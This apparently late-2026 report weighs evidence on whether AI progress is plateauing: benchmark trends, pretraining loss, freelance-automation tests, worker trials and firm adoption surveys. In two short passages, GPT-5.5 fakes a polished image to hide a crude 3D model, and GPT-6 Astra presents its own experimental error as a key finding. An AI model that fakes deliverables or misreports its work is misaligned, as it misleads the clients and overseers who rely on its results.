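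ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much the results depend on METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. Plausible errors in those estimates could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The series is therefore a better guide to the rate of progress, which is what would change in a plateau, than to the level of capability. METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, which would distort the doubling time as well, but this has not been tested.

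### Evidence beyond public tests

Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen, and is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next. Nobody has to write questions or grade answers to measure the loss, so it can't run out of hard questions as a test can.

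Loss normally falls more and more slowly even when training is going well. Some loss is unavoidable, because no model can predict text perfectly. Under standard scaling laws, each tenfold increase in computing power removes roughly the same percentage of the avoidable loss. If that percentage is 10% and the avoidable loss starts at 1, three such increases reduce it by 0.1, then 0.09, then 0.081. Shrinking reductions in loss are therefore a sign of a plateau only if they shrink faster than scaling laws predict.

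OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, METR calculated from that record that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This is strong evidence against a plateau in pretraining. But OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, and a model could get better at predicting that code by training on more code like it, so the decline may not have sped up as much on other kinds of text.

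Evidence from inside Anthropic also points to faster progress. METR estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range of uncertainty as about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate. The main evidence METR could publish is an internal version of Epoch's index, which still depends on test scores. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff found most informative.

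The evidence that remains public allows a less dramatic reading. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the scores and found that they also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. This reading still shows an acceleration, but it implies less progress to come because a jump from a bigger model may not recur.

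Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI would have to speed up researchers' work to double the pace of AI progress. Progress also depends on computing power, which AI does not speed up much, so better algorithms would have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast, which is the square of the speedup in algorithms. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten times because the easier ideas would run out sooner. This implies that AI's help must keep growing to sustain the new pace. If it stopped growing, progress would slow from its 2026 rate but not stop.

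Google DeepMind, by contrast, had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress as of October 2026, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the company attributed an above-trend score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. A month later, The News International quoted Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind as calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The two accounts conflict over how much AI is helping, but both describe continued progress rather than a plateau.

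Open problems in mathematics come closest to a test whose answers no model can have memorised, because nobody knew them. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, LessWrong, December 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most in any one of those years was four. Counterexamples, which can be easier to find by brute search, made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

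This measure will eventually saturate too. With 32 problems solved, the other 68 are probably harder on average, so the count could drop next year even if AI keeps improving. Most work also lacks a test of success as clear as checking a mathematical proof.

### How earlier plateau claims turned out

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved less on its predecessor than earlier generations had. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Many people took these reports to mean that AI in general was slowing down.

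But developers had already found another way to improve models. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train models to reason at length before replying. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) traces the results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In late 2023, the best model scored 39% and human experts scored 65%. In December 2024, about six weeks after the first reports of a slowdown, o3 scored 87.7%.

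The reports may well have been right about pretraining, but they mistakenly treated it as the only source of progress. OpenAI's loss record shows much slower improvement through 2025 than since, so the reversal in pretraining took more than a year.

GPT-5 caused a similar reaction in August 2025, this time because it was much anticipated but seemed only slightly better than existing products. By December, METR had measured a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, more than twice GPT-5's. By February 2026, its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with the lower end of the confidence interval still more than double GPT-5's horizon. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose only six points over roughly the same six months.

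| Sign of a plateau | Why it misled | What followed | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller gains from pretraining, late 2024 | Other training methods were improving | o3 passed human experts on GPQA | About six weeks |
| Disappointment with GPT-5, August 2025 | One release fell short of high expectations | METR's best horizon more than doubled | About four months |
| Slow gains on SWE-bench Verified, to February 2026 | Flawed problems left little room to improve | OpenAI's audit exposed the flaws | About six months |

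Forecasters who expected continued progress have also underestimated it. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave a one-in-five chance that it would exceed about 40 hours. METR's November figure is close to 40 hours. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the January revision, predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once developers were already spending a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning. Growth had not slowed by November 2026, though the forecast extends through 2027.

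These cases are few and all come from a period of fast progress, so they don't show that the next plateau claim will be wrong. The thirty-year stall in steam engines in Manchester's mills was real, even though steam engines improved for decades afterward. In these cases, though, a single disappointing model, test or training method was a poor basis for declaring a plateau.

### What a real plateau would look like

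In a real plateau, new models would stop improving on tests that still had plenty of solvable problems. The index would also have to stay flat long enough to rule out an ordinary gap between releases. Three months without a new record would leave it only 3.5 points below a trend of 14 points a year, which is within the margin of error for a model near the top of a test. After nine months, the shortfall would be 10.5 points and much harder to dismiss.

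On METR's measure, six months without improvement would leave the time horizon at about a third of what a 3.6-month doubling time predicts. Errors in measuring how long the tasks take humans could not easily explain a gap that large, especially since many of those errors would affect old and new models alike. The tasks would have to be long enough to measure the gap, and for much of 2026 they were too short.

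If AI capability plateaued, pretraining loss would fall by less than scaling laws predict, even as developers used more computing power. Models would stop improving at mathematics across problems of varied difficulty. Unreleased models would also stop improving. A company can hold back its best model for safety or commercial reasons, so anyone looking only at public models could mistake a delay in release for a plateau.

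If several of these happened together, a plateau would be the obvious explanation, but none had happened by early December 2026. The least dramatic evidence was Google DeepMind's report of steady progress.

### Fast progress, unfinished jobs

AI systems can improve rapidly on tests and still fall well short of the capability that ordinary jobs require. METR's tasks are mostly self-contained software work with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. METR compares them to work for a new hire or contractor who knows little about the project, and warns that agents do worse on messier tasks.

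A 50% success rate is also far too low for most work. Margondai and colleagues cite Toby Ord's analysis of how quickly horizons shrink at higher reliability. If an agent has the same chance of going wrong in each hour of a task and its 50% horizon is 40 hours, its 80% horizon is about 13 hours and its 99% horizon only about 35 minutes. All three would grow at the same rate as the models improved, so someone who needed 99% reliability could correctly say that AI was improving tenfold a year but couldn't yet be trusted with an hour's work.

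METR's November update included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI found a similar gap in its own work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) reports that neither of the top two models on Epoch AI's index met the standard Epoch AI expects of employees.

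Results from inside OpenAI are just as uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents there completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. But they failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the part of the system that runs finished models. An average across all this work would hide the difference between jobs an agent can nearly take over and jobs where it mostly fails.

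*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with horizons extrapolated from benchmarks. For September 2026, the extrapolation gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. Naam estimates that this is 133 times the horizon on real work at OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times that at Google (about 9 minutes). Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continued, it would be evidence of slower progress on real work as well as a lower level of capability.

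The comparison is very sensitive to which tasks people give agents. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, perhaps because the instructions are wrong, an agent must complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no agent can reach 80%, however capable it is. Researchers may also assign harder work as agents improve, which would hold down the success rate.

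## What tests on real work and randomised trials show

Usage figures don't show whether a firm was slow to adopt AI or the AI wasn't good enough. Experimenters can remove this doubt by deciding themselves where AI is used. Some give a model real work and have people judge the result. Others give an AI tool to workers chosen at random and compare them with workers who didn't get it. In either case, a poor result can't be due to managers not buying the tool or lawyers blocking it.

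### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) tests AI agents on projects that freelancers had already completed. Scale AI, a data company, built the index with the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. Scale AI chose freelance work because each project is self-contained and comes with a clear brief and a price. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200.

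The 240 projects came from 358 verified freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* reports that they span 23 fields and total over 6,000 hours of work, worth more than $140,000. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Another needed a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company, set to a recorded voiceover.

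Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what the professional delivered and decide whether a paying client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) published the first results in October, with a rate of 2.5% for the best agent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a large jump in mid-2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a much higher score for its November model.

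| Results from | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The margin of error on the latest score is about six points either way, so chance can't explain a rise this large. Gaps in the data can't explain it either. US export controls interrupted the test of Fable 5 after 218 projects, but 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, noted that the model would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed all the remaining projects.

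The best score on the index seemed to plateau, then nearly quadrupled in one round of results. Before that round, HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reported that by mid-2026 the best score had "barely moved" and was still under 5%.

Scores like these can stay low for a long time while models improve, because one bad part can ruin a whole project. Suppose each project has ten parts and the client rejects it if any of them is wrong. An agent that gets each part right 69% of the time will complete about 2.5% of projects. At 73% it will complete 4%, at 83% about 16%, and at 92% about 43%. These results are close to the four scores in the table, although success on each part never rises by more than ten points at a time. Real projects are messier, but the index probably understated early progress and has made recent progress look more sudden than it was.

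Better set-ups also contributed to the higher scores. In the mid-2026 round, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a powerful graphics chip where needed. It also added a second agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes. The newer scores therefore measure capability better, but the older models might also have scored higher with the same help. If so, the table overstates how much the models themselves improved.

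The Center for AI Safety capped Fable 5's spending at $150 per project. If every project had used the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, while the average project was worth about $600. With the same spending, a 41.3% success rate would lower the cost per acceptable result to about $360. Both figures are upper limits on spending because many projects didn't use the whole budget, but they leave out the time a client would need to work out which results to reject.

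An AI judge would make the test cheaper to run, but the Center for AI Safety found that its judge was far too lenient with new models. The center had tuned the judge to match human verdicts on older models, but the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25%. Good judging takes skill with professional software, which the agents also lack. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model and used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of it, which a judge could catch only by opening the 3D model. Tests that rely on AI graders may therefore exaggerate how close models are to professional quality, even if they rank the models correctly.

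The index also shows that METR's time horizons carry over poorly to other work. GPT-6 Astra has a 50% horizon of about 40 hours on METR's tasks, but it completed only 20.8% of all the freelance projects. With that horizon, it would complete about 80% of projects of median length if its risk of failure were the same in every hour of work. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. Agents still can't transcribe music, which can be quick for a skilled person, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

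Other kinds of work were much closer to automation from the start. GDPval, a 2025 OpenAI test, has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* gives examples such as preparing a price quote from a spreadsheet or answering an email about a retirement savings plan. Margondai and colleagues report that professionals rated the best 2025 model's work as good as or better than an expert's in just under half of tasks, although the graders often disagreed with each other. The best RLI score that autumn was 2.5%. Slow adoption is therefore more likely to be a deployment lag in the kinds of work GDPval tests than in animation or architecture.

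### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI tests models on work its own staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* set out the idea. In February 2026, an Epoch AI researcher tried to automate his own job, but the AI failed every task.

His colleagues have since expanded the test. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded models against the requirements they would apply to an employee's work, and considered a task fit to automate only if a model scored 100%. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with an average of 65%. In Hong's November report, Claude Fable 5.2 reached about 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models in that report met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

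AI that scores 65% may save less than 65% of the work, because the requirements it misses may be the hardest ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Someone would have had to understand the experiment well to notice the mistake, and might have had to rerun the experiment.

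No model passed any task, partly because Epoch removes tasks that models can already do. For example, it dropped a basic chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The law firm waiting for reliable drafts would do the same once it had them. But Epoch is a small organisation that studies AI, and most employers would probably take longer to start using it for work it can do.

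A similar test for software, FrontierCode 2.0 from the coding company Cognition, grades an AI's change to a program by whether the program's maintainers would accept it. This is a higher bar than passing hidden tests, as on SWE-bench Verified. In Anthropic's comparison, Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, up from 32.4% for Fable 5.1, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. The gain between the two Fable models was smaller on AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, where the score rose from 61.5% to 66.1%.

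These tests show a large shortfall in capability rather than a lag in deployment, since the researchers supplied the tools and nobody had to be persuaded to use them. They also show the shortfall shrinking much too fast for a plateau. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, putting it into a form a computer can check. The same model still failed 58.7% of the freelance projects.

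There is probably a deployment lag as well. According to Narayanan's slides, generative AI is involved in a few percent of US work hours, and a model that can complete 41.3% of a varied set of freelance projects could surely help with more than that. The two figures cover different kinds of work, so the gap between them doesn't measure the lag.

### Trials with workers

A model that can't finish a job alone may still help someone who can correct its mistakes. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* says that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task. Randomised trials can measure how much it helps them.

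METR ran one of the best-known trials in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers provided 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and even afterwards they thought it had made them 20% faster.

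These developers had access to the tools and were free to use them, so a refusal to adopt AI can't explain the result. They spent more time writing instructions, waiting and fixing the model's code than the tools saved them. Some were new to the main editing tool, so practice might have helped. But a developer who knew a project well may have been right not to use AI on it in early 2025. The trial also gives reason to doubt surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them.

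METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that AI now appeared to save developers time rather than add to it. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both results are compatible with no effect. METR thought the true gains were probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid having to do them unaided.

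A trial can miss a large gain from AI if developers hold back some of their tasks. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI then saves 25% of the developer's time. But if the developer submits only the tasks where AI makes no difference, the trial will find no gain. Random assignment was meant to take the decision to use AI away from developers, but they could still make it by choosing which tasks to submit. METR concluded that it needed a different trial design.

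In a much larger experiment, researchers at Microsoft and Harvard studied 7,137 office workers in 66 firms (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*). They gave a random selection access to Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into the programs the workers already used for email, meetings and documents. In the second half of the six-month trial, about 80% of the workers with access used it. Those users spent about two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. But the researchers found no clear change in the number or mix of tasks workers did.

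Two hours is 5% of a 40-hour week, a useful saving but much smaller than the gain from redesigning a job. The high rate of use also shows that getting people to try a tool was only a small part of the problem, since they adopted it and saved some time but went on doing much the same work.

Trials of AI agents, as opposed to assistants, are still rare. In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Harang Ju and Sinan Aral randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to create advertisements with either another person or an AI agent. People working with an agent produced at least 50% more per person and wrote better text, while pairs of people produced better images. The larger gain may reflect the agent's more active role and also the task, which was short and didn't depend on anyone outside the pair.

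Adding a person to an AI system doesn't guarantee a better result either. Margondai and colleagues discuss a meta-analysis of 106 experiments and conclude that a person and an AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Most of those experiments used simpler systems than today's models, and their results varied enormously. Still, the experiments suggest that some disappointing results come from people relying on AI at the wrong moments, which training those people could fix without a better model.

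### Why individual gains may not reach the firm

Suppose five people at a firm work on a contract one after another. It waits in each person's queue for two days, then takes them two hours. If AI halves everyone's working time, the firm saves five hours of labour, but the client still waits about ten days. The firm can turn the saved hours into extra output if it has more contracts to work on, or into lower costs if it needs fewer staff. Otherwise the employees just have less work to do.

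The Copilot users' shorter evenings may be a case of this. Workers who produce the same amount with less unpaid overtime are better off, but their employer's output hasn't changed. If statisticians never counted those overtime hours, measured productivity won't change either. So executives who report no effect from AI and employees who report saving time could both be right.

The Copilot trial leaves open whether AI can change how firms work, because the researchers gave the tool to individual workers, many of whose colleagues didn't have it. One person can answer email faster, but usually can't cancel a weekly meeting or remove an approval step alone.

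The trial is therefore good evidence that AI tools don't reorganise a firm by themselves, but it can't show why the firms stayed the same. The contract may wait two days at each desk because nobody has thought to change the procedure. This would be a deployment lag, and the firm could fix it. If it is instead waiting for a court or a client, the delay is a weak link.

Researchers could learn more by giving AI to whole firms at random and helping some of them reorganise, but the trial would have to be very large. Suppose they gave AI to 33 of 66 firms, and growth in output per worker at each firm typically differed from the average by 15 percentage points. The margin of error on the difference between the two groups would be about seven points. The trial would probably miss a gain of 4% or 5%, even though a gain of that size across the whole economy would be very important.

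### Tidy tasks and old models

Most of these tests leave out the work of deciding what needs doing. By the time an agent sees a freelance project, the client has chosen what to buy, gathered the files and written a brief. Margondai and colleagues point out a related omission in the popular claim that models do GDPval tasks about a hundred times faster and cheaper than experts. That comparison includes only the cost of running the model, and leaves out writing the instructions, checking the result and fitting it into other work.

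Sampling finished jobs makes this problem worse. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can't Finish Without You* describes a test by the freelance marketplace Upwork on 322 jobs, all of which human freelancers had completed to the client's satisfaction. The article calls this the most favourable kind of work for automation. The sample therefore excluded jobs that clients abandoned or that the client and freelancer never agreed on.

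Missing context can also make models look worse than they would be in a workplace. A freelancer who is unsure what a client means can ask, and an employer can give an agent examples of past work and correct its early mistakes. An agent that fails when given only a written brief might succeed with a week of feedback. But if it needed the same feedback for every new project, it would still fall short in capability.

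The length of a test can reverse its result. Margondai and colleagues cite RE-Bench, which compares agents with human experts on AI research tasks. The best agents scored about four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but with 32 hours the experts scored twice as high. Newer agents can work for much longer, so this result is out of date, but a short trial may still favour AI. Short trials with workers have a different problem, since six months is rarely long enough for a firm to change its procedures and retrain its staff.

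A fixed set of jobs also becomes less representative as clients change what they ask for. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance services was shifting and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and more hours. Freelancers could therefore still have plenty of work even if an agent could complete every project in the 2025 sample.

The models in worker trials are usually old by the time the results appear. If a trial takes six months and its results are published a year later, the models are at least 18 months old. The time horizon on METR's tasks has recently doubled about every 3.6 months, so 18 months would bring five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. A finding that AI didn't help in such a trial is therefore weak evidence about current models. The trial's findings about the firms may stay true for longer, because firms change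 much more slowly.

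## What surveys of firms show

Randomised trials cover a few dozen firms at most, so researchers have to survey firms to find out how AI is spreading through the rest of the economy. Surveys cover almost every industry and produce results quickly, but the results are easy to misread. In 2025 one survey led to a false alarm about falling AI use. Two months later, a change in its wording raised its headline figure by about as much as the figure grew over the whole of the next year.

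### The Census Bureau's fortnightly survey

The US Census Bureau has asked about AI in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey since September 2023. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026), the bureau selects about 1.2 million businesses with employees, in every industry except farming, and divides them into six panels of roughly 200,000. It contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business gets the questions once every 12 weeks for a year. Only about 10% of businesses, or some 117,000, replied in the winter of 2025–26.

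Until November 2025, the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey* (2025) asked firms, "did this business use Artificial Intelligence (AI) in producing goods or services?" The question covered the previous two weeks, and the bureau gave examples such as machine learning, virtual agents and voice recognition. Firms can answer only yes, no or "do not know", so a bank that runs every loan application through AI and a bakery whose owner asked a chatbot to write one advert both count as a yes.

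The result also depends on whether researchers count firms or workers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three surveys from the end of 2025. The Census survey put AI use at about 18% of firms, a survey of individuals put it at 41% of workers, and the Atlanta Fed's survey of business leaders put it at 78%. *Every AI Adoption Number Is True* (Brown, 2026) explains that the Atlanta figure weights each firm by its number of employees. If nine firms with ten employees each don't use AI, and a tenth firm with 910 employees uses it somewhere in its business, only 10% of the firms use AI, but 91% of the workers have an employer that does. Neither figure shows how many of the 910 use AI themselves.

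The low response rate makes the level uncertain too. If firms that use AI were twice as likely to reply as other firms, a measured rate of 24.6% would mean a true rate of about 14%. If they were half as likely to reply, the true rate would be about 39%. Weighting the replies by firm size and industry corrects only part of this bias. The trend is more reliable than the level, as long as the bias stays roughly constant.

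### The false alarm of September 2025

In September 2025, Torsten Sløk, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, published a chart of the Census figures by firm size. *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies* showed AI use among firms with 250 or more employees falling from about 14% in early summer to about 12% in August. Each point on the chart was an average of six surveys, one full cycle of the panels. Sløk concluded that the data were starting to show a slowdown at large companies.

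News outlets quickly reported the decline. Wilkins wrote of "signs of a major slowdown" in *Data Shows That AI Use Is Now Declining at Large Companies*. ITPro's *Large enterprises could be wavering on AI adoption* more cautiously called the decline small and perhaps temporary. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people a month earlier, so the chart seemed to fit the view that the models had stalled and customers had noticed.

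There were reasons at the time to doubt that the dip in AI use among large firms was meaningful. Fortune (2025) pointed out that use was still rising among the smallest businesses, and that the share of firms expecting to use AI in the next six months had not fallen. According to Allen, use across firms of all sizes grew by 68% in the year to September 2025. There are also few large firms, so their averages are noisy. If 1,000 of them replied over a full cycle, the margin of error would be about two percentage points, as large as the dip.

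Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, redrew the chart a year later. By then the bureau had broadened its question, and under the new wording about 30% of the large firms used AI in February 2026 and 40.7% in October. The jump from 12% to 30% reflects both real growth and the new wording. But the wording stayed the same during the rise from 30% to 40.7%, an increase of more than a third in eight months.

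The dip may still have been real, because some large companies were giving up on AI projects in 2025. *New Data Reveals AI Adoption In Corporate Spaces Leveling Off* (Mousicos, 2025) cites an S&P Global finding that the share of companies abandoning most of their generative AI pilots had risen from 17% to 42%. Even if the chart correctly recorded a pause, it was a mistake to treat two months of data from one group of firms as the start of a trend.

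Firms' plans can help predict AI adoption a few months ahead. Allen's note for the Federal Reserve (2026) reports that about 9% of firms at the start of 2025 planned to use AI within six months, and that actual use was in line with this by the end of June. TechInformed describes a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper in which just over 20% of firms in late 2025 expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Firms were too optimistic in 2023, when they expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter and it grew by 14%. Their plans also don't show whether they are waiting for better models or for their own IT departments.

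### What changes of wording did

In November 2025, the Census Bureau changed its survey question about AI use, replacing "producing goods or services" with "any of its business functions". The share of firms reporting AI use immediately rose from about 10% to 17%. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to uses in marketing, administration and finance that the old question had left out.

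The bureau had found the problem by interviewing respondents. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes its explanation. Some firms thought the question didn't apply to them because they didn't see themselves as producers of goods or services. Others said no, then mentioned using AI for hiring or accounting. A Census economist who worked on the survey still opposed the change, because it would mean losing track of growth since 2023.

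Multiplying the old series by a constant does not make it comparable with the new one. The Economic Innovation Group found that the gap between the two measures varied by industry, and it probably varies by firm size too. Scaling up the large firms' 12% by the overall jump would give about 21%, but they reported about 30% by February. Either AI use at large firms rose sharply during the winter, or the new wording raised their figure more than other firms', perhaps because they have more of the departments that the old question left out.

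Even the reworded Census question may miss many firms that use AI. The European Union's survey gives firms a list of eight AI technologies and asks about any business purpose. In that survey, five times as many firms use AI for some purpose as use it for production. The St. Louis Fed applied that ratio to the United States, where about 7% of firms used AI for production in early 2025, and estimated that 34% used it for any purpose. The share measured with the reworded Census question was half that. One likely reason is that people remember more uses when they see a list.

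The bureau changed the question again in October 2026 to comply with Executive Order 14434. Willison reports that it now asks whether firms use "Super Intelligence or SI", and adds that this was formerly called AI. A shop owner who uses a chatbot to answer emails might well say no. The bureau also changed the examples, which now include generative tools for marketing and coding, and these could prompt other firms to say yes. The two effects could cancel out in the total but still distort the figures for particular industries.

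So far the total has hardly moved. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* lists every reading since the 2025 change. Total use was 24.6% in the last survey before the new name, then 24.2% and 25.0%. It had been rising by about half a point per survey since July, so those two readings are 0.9 and 0.6 points below the trend. Both gaps are well within the normal noise, since use fell by 1.4 points between two surveys in early 2026 with no change of wording. The figure for health care and social assistance dropped by three points with the new name, but it had changed by that much before. It will be January 2027 before all six panels have answered the new question, and a forecaster who sees a dip before then should suspect the wording first.

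### Ramp's payment records

Payment records don't depend on how a survey question is worded. Ramp, the corporate card company, counts a business as an AI adopter if it paid for an AI product that month. Mousicos reported in June 2025 that adoption in Ramp's index seemed to be levelling off at 41% after ten months of growth. Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) reported a recovery in November. A month later, Ramp published *Business AI adoption flatlines*.

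| Month | Businesses paying for AI | How Ramp or the press described it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 41% | Levelling off |
| October 2025 | 44.8% | Re-accelerating |
| November 2025 | 45% | Flat |
| December 2025 | 46.6% | Biggest monthly rise since April |
| July 2026 | 56% | |
| September 2026 | 55.9% | |

The descriptions changed far more than the data did. Adoption rose by 0.9 points in the month of the "re-acceleration" and by about 0.2 in the month when it "flatlined". Ramp revised its method before the 2026 figures, which come from TechInformed and Benaich (2026, *AI adoption in 2026*), so some of the increase since 2025 may reflect better tracking.

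Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, thought a leap in the models' abilities had driven adoption up earlier in 2025, and that adoption paused in November because the effect had worn off. He thought a new rise would need either better models or firms learning from early adopters how to use the existing ones. He expected both, but thought the second more likely, because adoption was still growing in retail, construction and manufacturing, where it had been low. Adoption rose again in December, but that doesn't show whether he was right. Growth was broad across industries, as it would be if firms were learning from each other, but Google had also just released Gemini 3, and Ramp's customers were buying more from OpenAI and Anthropic as well.

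Between July and September 2026, Ramp's index barely moved, while AI use in the Census survey rose from 21.5% to 23.8%. This difference is more likely to come from whom and what Ramp measures than from firms losing interest because the models had stopped improving, which should have flattened both series. Ramp's customers adopted AI earlier than most firms, so there may be fewer willing adopters left among them. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) also notes that the index leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software. A firm that starts using AI in one of these ways shows up in the Census figures but not in Ramp's.

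### What executives report and expect

Knowing that a firm uses AI doesn't show whether AI has made any difference there. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked about both. It covered senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Of these firms, 69% used AI. More than two-thirds of the executives used it themselves, for an average of 1.5 hours a week, less than 4% of a 40-hour week.

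About nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no effect on employment at their firm over the past three years, and 89% saw no effect on productivity, which the researchers defined as sales per employee. These answers make large gains at most firms unlikely, but they don't rule out small ones. Sales per employee can easily rise 4% one year and fall 3% the next for reasons unrelated to AI, and no executive could spot a gain of half a percent among such changes. Even the programmers in METR's trial misjudged how AI had affected their own working time.

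The same executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or a little under 0.5% a year. They also expect it to raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7%, so nearly half of the productivity gain would come from employing fewer people. US executives expect a larger productivity gain of 2.25%. US employees, the only employees surveyed, expect AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

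Very little of this expected gain can come from new adopters, because the executives think the share of firms using AI will rise only from 69% to 75%. Most of the gain must come from current users getting more out of AI. A plateau in capability would wipe out much of it if the executives are counting on better models, but not if they are counting on reorganising their firms around the models they already have. Their record on short-term plans lends the forecast little support, since it is easier to know whether a firm will be using AI in six months than how productive it will be in three years.

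The Census Bureau has twice asked firms that use AI extra questions about jobs. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares the results.

| Effect of AI on total employment in the last six months | December 2023 – February 2024 | November 2025 – February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Increased | 2.8% | 2.3% |
| Decreased | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| No change | 94.6% | 95.7% |

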